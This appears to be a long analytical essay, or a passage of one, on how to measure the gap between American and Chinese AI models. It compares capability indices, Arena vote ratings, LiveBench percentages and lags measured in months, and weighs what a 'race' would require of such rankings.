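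### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability number for each model predicts its score on each benchmark. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

A model's *time horizon* is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the index measures something that most single benchmarks measure less well.

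The remaining variation has a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which some index makers use to choose weights, to benchmark scores. The largest component corresponds roughly to the ECI. The next, which the article calls "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

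*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with its own index, built from other benchmarks, and finds that the two rank 118 model versions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumption, they would still put about 500 of the 6,903 pairs of models in opposite orders, mostly pairs with similar scores.

A rough calculation shows why a small lead on the index settles so little. Suppose general capability accounts for 81% of the variation on every benchmark and the rest is random. Suppose also that models' ECI scores have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 12 points. (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts the best models' progress at 1.16 standard deviations a year, and Epoch puts it at 14 points.) The model with the higher ECI should then win on about this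 share of benchmarks:

| Lead on the ECI | Benchmarks on which the leader scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 89% |
| 20 points | 99% |

A model with a 20-point lead, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, beats the weaker model on nearly every benchmark, but if the lead is only five points, the weaker model should still win on about a quarter of them. Kimi K3 can therefore win at front-end coding and still have a lower overall score.

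### American and Chinese models on the index

The table lists each company's highest-scoring model if it scored above 155, using data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Epoch estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the index on 500 random resamples of the data.

| Model | Company | Country | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | US | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
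| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | US | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | US | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | China | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | US | 12 August | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | China | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
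| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | US | 5 August | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 5.2 points. Their intervals overlap slightly, but if the errors are independent, the chance that K3 is actually ahead is only about 2%, because both models would have to be near the unlikely ends of their ranges. The order within each country is much less clear. There is roughly a 30% chance that Qwen 3.8 Max is ahead of K3, and about a 40% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of Fable 5.

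The American lead on this index comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. K3 scored slightly above the best models from Google, Meta and xAI, but all three differences are within the margin of error.

The intervals reflect only the scores that Epoch AI has collected, and new results can change a model's score even when the model itself has not changed. In an earlier version of the data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. Some intervals are also very wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scores 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, and the top of that range is above K3's score.

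### What the best model leaves out

Comparing top scores doesn't show how many strong models a country has. In the same data, 17 American models and three Chinese models scored above 155. They came from five American companies and three Chinese companies. These counts are useful alongside the 5.2-point gap in top scores for judging whether a country's position depends on one firm.

Ho and colleagues point out that the ECI also leaves out price and speed. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that the top American systems still scored higher on benchmarks but that Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers with lower prices. China Daily reported that in the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. That ranking covers only OpenRouter,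 so it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

China also leads on openness. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the highest-rated open-weight model in March 2026 on Arena, the evaluator whose front-end coding test K3 won in July. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company might find the best open model more useful than a more capable closed one. Neither country led on both capability and openness.

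### Ratings from users' votes

Arena's main ranking does not use fixed questions. A user types a request, sees answers from two models without knowing which they are, and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with a method that resembles the Elo system for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes, counting a tie as half a vote each, is

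1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the rival's rating in place of the question's difficulty. Only the gap between the two ratings enters the formula, so the ratings have no natural zero. The table converts some gaps into vote shares. The third column gives the percentages that Stanford HAI reports.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap as Stanford HAI's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
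|---|---|---|---|
| Top American and Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Top closed and open-weight models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Top closed and open-weight models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Illustration | 300 | – | 85% |

The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464, and it would change if Arena had started its ratings from a different number. The expected share of votes would still be 56%, so it is a better way to report the gap.

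### Whether the gap has "effectively closed"

Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" is based on these ratings. A 56% share is close to an even split, and a user who switched from the American model to the Chinese one would often notice little difference. But the gap had grown over the previous year, from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. It was also larger than the 22 points that separated the top four American companies.

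The ECI shows a much larger gap at the same time. In mid-March 2026 its top American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about ten points ahead of its top Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. By the rough calculation above, GPT-5.4 Pro should win on about 89% of benchmarks. Part of the disagreement may be because Epoch's data do not include Arena's top Chinese model that month, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

A more general explanation is that the two measures use different tasks. Many of the requests people type into Arena are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, which pushes the votes towards an even split. The ECI includes benchmarks on which the best models still fail. It is therefore fair to call the gap "effectively closed" for ordinary chat, but not for the hardest work.

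Votes also have their own biases. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that users may favor longer answers or a certain style regardless of accuracy, and that developers who can test several variants privately gain an advantage. If a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 8 points too high on average. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants to raise the ranking of its Llama 4 model, which Meta disputed.

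The ratings also have some statistical uncertainty. The top 15 models on Arena's text ranking spanned about 46 points in early 2026, and many of their confidence intervals overlapped. Stanford HAI's report rates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 in one chart and a version of it at about 1,510 in another. Differences of this size matter for the order of the top four companies, but they are too small to erase a 39-point gap.

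Ratings can also hide disagreement because they place all models on a single scale. Suppose users prefer model P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, each time by two votes to one. If each pair gets the same number of votes, all three models receive the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even split in every pair.

### Where October's 3% came from

The gap of about 3% in the earlier table of nine indicators comes instead from scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. China Daily reported the gap in October 2026 and credited Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the underlying scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

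This percentage resembles Stanford HAI's 2.7%, but the two have nothing to do with each other. A LiveBench score has a meaningful zero, so its ratio is at least a real quantity. The difficulty is that the ratio depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If the two models kept the same difference in capability and took easier or harder benchmarks with the same slope, item response theory predicts these scores:

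| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| 83.4% | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 13% |

A percentage gap on a benchmark shrinks as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the trailing country isn't catching up. This effect cannot explain all of the drop Bloomberg Intelligence reported, from 15% early in 2026 to 3%. With the same difference in scores as today, the gap would have been 15% only if the leading models had scored close to zero, and they did not. Chinese models must therefore have caught up on LiveBench to some extent.

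The gap followed a different path on the ECI. The table combines scores from Epoch's data with Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages. The June figure comes from The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

| Date in 2026 | Gap on LiveBench | Gap on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 15% | 8.6 points |
| May | 9% | 8.2 points |
| June | 6% | 8.9 points |
| August | – | 5.2 points |
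| September | 3% | – |

From the start of the year to June, the LiveBench gap fell by more than half while the ECI gap hardly changed. The ECI gap then narrowed in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it combines dozens of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also found LiveBench to be one of the poorest predictors of time horizons, worse than guessing the average.

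A gap of 2.3 points may also be partly luck. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of about 82% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Faulty questions add more error. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks, not including LiveBench, in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, described DeepSeek's model as comparable to the leading American systems but warned that such rankings change. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

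Other evaluators have disagreed about whether the gap is growing. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April, and concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder, which suspects the centre of having a political agenda, reported that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI placed the model about level with GPT-5, and the ECI also scores them similarly, at 149.2 and 150.

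## Leads measured in months

A *lag* is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. If American models first solved half the tasks on a benchmark in August and Chinese models did so the following April, China's lag on that benchmark is eight months.

Months have advantages over points and percentages. Zero months means that both countries reached the same level at the same time, so a lag of eight months is twice as long as a lag of four, whereas 60 points on a rescaled index don't represent twice as much as 30. The unit is the same for chips, models and factory robots. Rescaling a benchmark, for example by squaring every score, changes the gap between two models' scores but not the date on which anyone first passed a given mark, so the lag stays the same.

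The economist Pavle Sicherl worked out the general method in the 1970s, to compare countries' economic and social development, and called it *time distance*. For a level L of any indicator,

time distance at L = date when Y reached L − date when X reached L.

The lag can differ between levels. A country may trail by two years at a low level and by two months at a higher one, so a single figure is either the lag at one level, usually the highest the trailing country has reached, or an average over several levels.

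### Choosing which models to match

Two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to decide which American model a Chinese one has caught up with. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried three ways of deciding this for Kimi K3 in July. The table gives the results on two indices that combine many benchmarks, Epoch AI's ECI and Artificial Analysis's index.

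| Method | ECI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the first American model that scored higher | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Count from the last American record-holder that scored lower | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Fit a trend line to each country's best models and compare the lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

Counting K3's lag from a better model makes it too short, because K3 has not reached that model's level, and counting from a worse one makes it too long. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which treat both countries alike and show whether the lag is growing. But the result depends on the type of curve fitted, and a sudden improvement hardly moves the line. Trend lines could therefore understate the progress of K3, which did much better than China's trend on the Artificial Analysis index.

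The choice of index mattered more than the method. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older.

Small rules for handling near-ties can also change the measured lead by months. Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their ECI scores are within one point. Each day, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last equal or worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 24 April 2026, scored 149.2, and GPT-5 scored 150. Under the one-point rule the two are equal, so Epoch AI counts the lag from the release of the slightly better GPT-5 Pro, which gives 6.5 months. Without the rule, the lag would be counted from the release of GPT-5 and would be 8.5 months.

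Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had come out four days before V4 Pro and scored higher on the ECI, at 151. Its lag was only five months.

The lag also depends on the day. The table applies Epoch's rule to the scores that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | First American model more than one point better | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.1 months |
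| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5.9 months |

K3 cut the lag by almost three months overnight. The lag then grew by a day every day, because no Chinese company released a better model. Quoting the lag just after a big Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is, so an average over many days is a fairer summary.

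### The main estimates

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind on average. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples used to estimate uncertainty. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

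The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), used its own tests to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine are not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

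CAISI scored the models with a simple form of item response theory in which tasks differ only in difficulty. Each extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and estimated the lag from those lines.

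DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
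| FrontierScience | natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and lost badly on hacking and both non-public tests. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so the single hacking benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 on a plain average of the nine percentages and 7.7 points behind on an average by domain. The domain weights lengthen the lag, although CAISI can reasonably reply that three similar mathematics tests shouldn't count three times.

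A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot rerun the non-public tests. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. The ECI, which uses different benchmarks, gives a similar lag for V4 Pro under the stricter matching rule. I therefore trust eight months as an estimate for this model, but not for China as a whole, since K2.6 scored higher on the ECI.

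CAISI's other evaluations are less useful for measuring the lag. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American ones. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 in July 2026, but they tested only hacking and gave no figure in months. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

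The British institute, AISI, did give a figure for two slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, was about level with a four-month-old American model on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it was level with one almost seven months old. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests of models from most of 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months.

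| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 with stricter matching |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks | April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks | April 2026 | about 2 |
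| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking | mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–6.1 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. They are not six independent findings, since three of them use the ECI.

### How a gap can close while the lag remains

These estimates measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead compared how good the best models were on the same day, and found in the spring that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". That finding seems to contradict the estimates because it concerns a different kind of gap.

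Suppose an American model scores 96% on a test in January and its successor scores 98% in September, when a Chinese model first reaches 96%. The gap in September is two points, which most users would not notice, but the lag is eight months. Scores rise slowly near the top of a test, so a small gap in points can mean a lag of many months.

In June 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6%, according to ChinaTechNews, while the lag on the ECI was about six months. The two figures come from different tests. The performance gap matters more to a company that wants a chatbot, and the lag matters more to someone who wants to know how long the United States would keep a new capability to itself.

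### The same gap can be seven months or sixteen

A lag depends on how fast the leader has been improving as well as on how far behind the follower is. If the leader improves at a steady rate,

lag = gap in points / points the leader gains per year.

According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 6 ECI points a year until the first *reasoning model* appeared in September 2024, and have gained 14 a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. A gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months at the old rate and about seven months at the new one. The lag can therefore more than halve without the follower getting any closer in capability.

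The real figures show the same pattern. On 1 April 2024 the best Chinese model on the ECI was 9.5 points behind the best American one, and the lag was 12.6 months. On 15 June 2026 the gap was 8.9 points and the lag was 6.1 months. China's deficit in points had barely changed, but American companies had covered that distance in about half the time. (Both lags are shorter than the formula predicts, because they count from the first better American model.)

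If a country stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up, the gap in what the models can do grows. A country seven months behind trails by 3.5 points when the leader gains 6 points a year, and by about 8 points when the leader gains 14.

### How long catching up would take

If China is "seven months behind," it has reached the level the leader had seven months ago, but it won't necessarily catch up in seven months. scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Catching up with the leader takes longer still, because the leader keeps advancing.

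Suppose the gap is 8 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 16.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago was the leader where the follower is now? | 8 / 14 | 7 months |
| When will the follower reach the leader's present level? | 8 / 16 | 6 months |
| When will the follower draw level with the leader? | 8 / (16 − 14) | 4 years |

If the follower gains 14 points a year or fewer, it never catches up with the leader, even though it passes each of the leader's earlier levels after some delay.

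scaling01 applied the forward-looking method to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 and whose ECI scaling01 estimated at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. That is nearly twice the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months. Part of the difference is that Mythos Preview was well above the American trend when it came out.

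The follower's speed may also depend on the leader's. Chinese developers derive some of their progress from American models and chips, as tilmanr and Schaeffer point out. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of that progress, and a trend line fitted to recent Chinese models would predict too early a date.

Security officials need to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's hacking abilities without safeguards. But the lag it measured, four to seven months, is backward-looking, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

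### Models that the public cannot use

Analysts can usually date a model only from its release, but companies may use it internally for months before that. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the lag of any Chinese model that reaches the same level, although the early version may have differed from the one launched.

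Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the correction matters only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. scaling01 thinks they do, and suggests that more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. Holding models back probably makes the published lags too short, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

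### Each dimension has its own lag

Leads measured in months still need weights, because even a single model can have different lags on different benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics, so it was less than three months behind on those benchmarks. On AISI's simulated networks, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model of its day. K3 led the world at front-end coding in July, but was one to three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and more than seven months behind at hard mathematics.

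Countries differ on more than models. Suppose country B trails country A by 6 months on models and 18 months on computing power, and leads by 12 months on use. The table combines the three gaps using the equal weights and the two expert panels' weights from the earlier comparison of methods.

| Weights on models, computing power, use | B's position |
|---|---|
| 1/3 each | 4 months behind |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 months behind |
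| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 2.4 months ahead |

An analyst who reports one of these averages has chosen how many months of lead on models count as much as one month of lead on use. A and B still can't be ranked by dominance, because A is ahead on two dimensions and B on one.

Converting gaps to months is a kind of normalisation, because it divides each gap by the leader's speed. If the leader gains 20 points a year on models and 2 points a year on use, a follower 10 points behind on models and 1 point behind on use is six months behind on both. Small differences on slow-moving dimensions therefore become long lags, which can dominate a plain average.

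CAISI and Epoch AI combine the benchmarks into one score and measure a single lag on it, instead of averaging separate lags. The combined score depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI explicitly weights its five domains equally, while Epoch's weights depend mostly on which benchmarks it includes.

### Forecasts of a Chinese lead

A forecast that China will take the lead has to name a leaderboard, and the choice can determine whether the forecast comes true. In 2025 the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened the prediction to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

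Before the result was due, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* specified that, to count as taking the lead, a Chinese lab had to reach first place on a widely followed ranking of broad capability and stay visible there after routine updates. It added, "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar."

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless graded the forecast a hit, because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July. It noted that this was a lead on one task, not overall supremacy. The forecast failed the forecasters' own published test. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September.

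The 2024 edition of the same publication predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it across a range of reasoning benchmarks. The forecast did not mention China, but the 2025 edition counted it as correct because of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition; 97.3% to 96.4% on another mathematics benchmark; and 49.2% to 48.9% on a software engineering benchmark. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so R1's lead there was less than one question. The forecast was correct as worded, though o1 stayed ahead on other tests.

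Other forecasts have not yet resolved. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. On these projections, whether China will lead in AI by the end of 2027 depends on which index is used.

A question's closing date also matters. When K3 came out, one analyst guessed that its ECI would be 157 to 158, and scaling01's followers expected 158 to 159. Within days, scaling01 made a first calculation from the few results available and got 155.5, which was below both ranges. By September, Epoch's score was 157.3, which was within the analyst's range.

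## What a race needs from a ranking

A forecaster who predicts that China will take the lead only has to name a leaderboard. Calling the competition a race also assumes that it has an end and that it matters who is ahead then. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

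Spelled out, the step from a lead to a race has four premises:

1. There is one finish line.
2. A single scale measures progress towards it.
3. One country is ahead on that scale.
4. The country that is ahead at the finish gains a large and lasting advantage.

The usual conclusion is that the leader must go as fast as it can. This follows only if the gain from speed also outweighs any extra risk of accidents or conflict.

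The case for racing depends little on whether one country is ahead. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, the argument after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 was that America had seemed comfortably ahead, R1 suggested that China could at least draw level, and so America had to race harder. A leader must protect its lead, a country that is level must pull away, and a follower must catch up, so every ranking leads to the same advice. The size of the lead matters much more to people who want to slow down, since it limits how much delay they think the United States can risk.

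### One finish line or several

Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that people have many ideas of what the countries are racing towards, including using AI in the economy, building robots, and creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. AGI at least sounds like a finish line, while the work of putting AI into factories has no end point.

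Even some of the strongest advocates of an American lead reject the image of a race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

The best candidate for a finish line is the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. Each generation of models would then help build the next one sooner, and a country that got there first could pull away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that this speed-up has begun. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors.

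If that is right, the threshold matters even to countries that aren't aiming for it. But Amodei also describes a process that is starting gradually and at several companies. Models might take over writing code, then running experiments, then deciding which experiments to run, and one country could be first to automate the coding and another the experiments. Crossing the threshold would then take perhaps several years, during which the lead could change hands.

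### How a goal can fix the weights

A goal can justify choosing one set of weights over another, and the lack of such a justification has been the main objection to a single scale. Suppose the four invented countries want only to automate AI research, and that this takes good models and computing power but no use of AI by ordinary businesses. Business use then gets a weight of zero. The countries rank A, B, C, D on both models and computing power, so their overall order is the same however the analyst splits the weight between the two, and people who agree on the goal don't need to agree on exact weights.

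If the goal is instead economic growth, and only use contributes to it, the order becomes D, B, A, C and is just as definite.

The strongest argument for a single scale therefore replaces a dispute about weights with a dispute about goals. Most governments have more than one goal, so they must weigh their goals against each other. If a country's research score is the average of its scores for models and computing power (85 for A, 60 for B, 50 for C and 25 for D), and its growth score is its score for use, then which country leads depends on how much a government cares about research and growth.

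| Share of the weight on research | Leader |
|---|---|
| less than 2/9 | D |
| between 2/9 and 4/9 | B |
| more than 4/9 | A |

A government that gives both goals equal weight would put A first, but one that gives research a third of the weight would put B first.

### If the goal is to automate AI research

Anthropic splits the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first because it expects model capabilities to bring the most consequential geopolitical changes and to drive adoption. It treats computing power as the decisive input, arguing that talent, data and better algorithms matter only with enough chips.

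That is a minimum rule like the one Liebig proposed for crops, at least below some threshold of computing power. Above the threshold, Anthropic says that better algorithms multiply computing power but don't replace it. Finding them also takes experiments, which use chips. Anthropic does, however, allow trade-offs across its four fronts. It accepts that China could make up for having slightly less intelligent models by using them more widely and selling them more cheaply.

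There is good evidence that the United States leads towards this goal. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from about 4% of Nvidia's to 2% in 2027, and a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The United States also has the best models, so it leads on both dimensions that matter for this goal.

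CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, cites a less reassuring estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028. Both forecasts could be true, because half of Chinese demand may still be small next to Nvidia's output, especially if Chinese companies plan their work around a shortage.

It is harder to explain why Chinese models are so close with so few chips. Anthropic credits Chinese talent, but also smuggling, data centres abroad, and distillation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* considers distillation only part of the explanation, because Chinese laboratories publish reports describing innovations that American AI leaders recognise as real. One is *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Moonshot builds this into training, and the resulting model runs on four-bit numbers.

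If such methods can replace chips, limiting China's supply of them will achieve less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it competes with the Chinese models it wants Washington to hold back.

### If the goal is economic growth

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for giving use the most weight. Ding argues that technologies such as electricity and the computer raise productivity mainly by spreading through many industries, which takes decades, so the countries that adopt them widely gain the most. He rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industry while its profits are high. In his account, wide adoption depends more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

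Ding's evidence is mostly historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues this was because American firms used computers across more of the economy.

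A few cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market or Japan's financial crash. AI may also differ from electricity. Ding's argument depends on slow diffusion, which gives followers time to learn from the inventor, but Microsoft describes AI as the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history. If AI came to do much of the work itself, a country might need fewer engineers to adopt it.

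People who want more weight on use often assume that this puts China ahead, but Ding reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that the ability to deploy AI at scale in places such as factories, ports, power grids and hospitals determines power, and that China may already be years ahead. Ding's 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit" found that the country ranked far better on producing new technology than on spreading it.

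Surveys do not settle the matter. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, compares three of them.

| Survey | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | organisations using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
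| Microsoft, November 2025 | people of working age using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China leads the United States in the SAS survey, the two are level in McKinsey's, and the United States leads in Microsoft's. CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages amount to about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so China has more users even there. Growth in output per person depends more on the percentage of people who use AI than on the total number.

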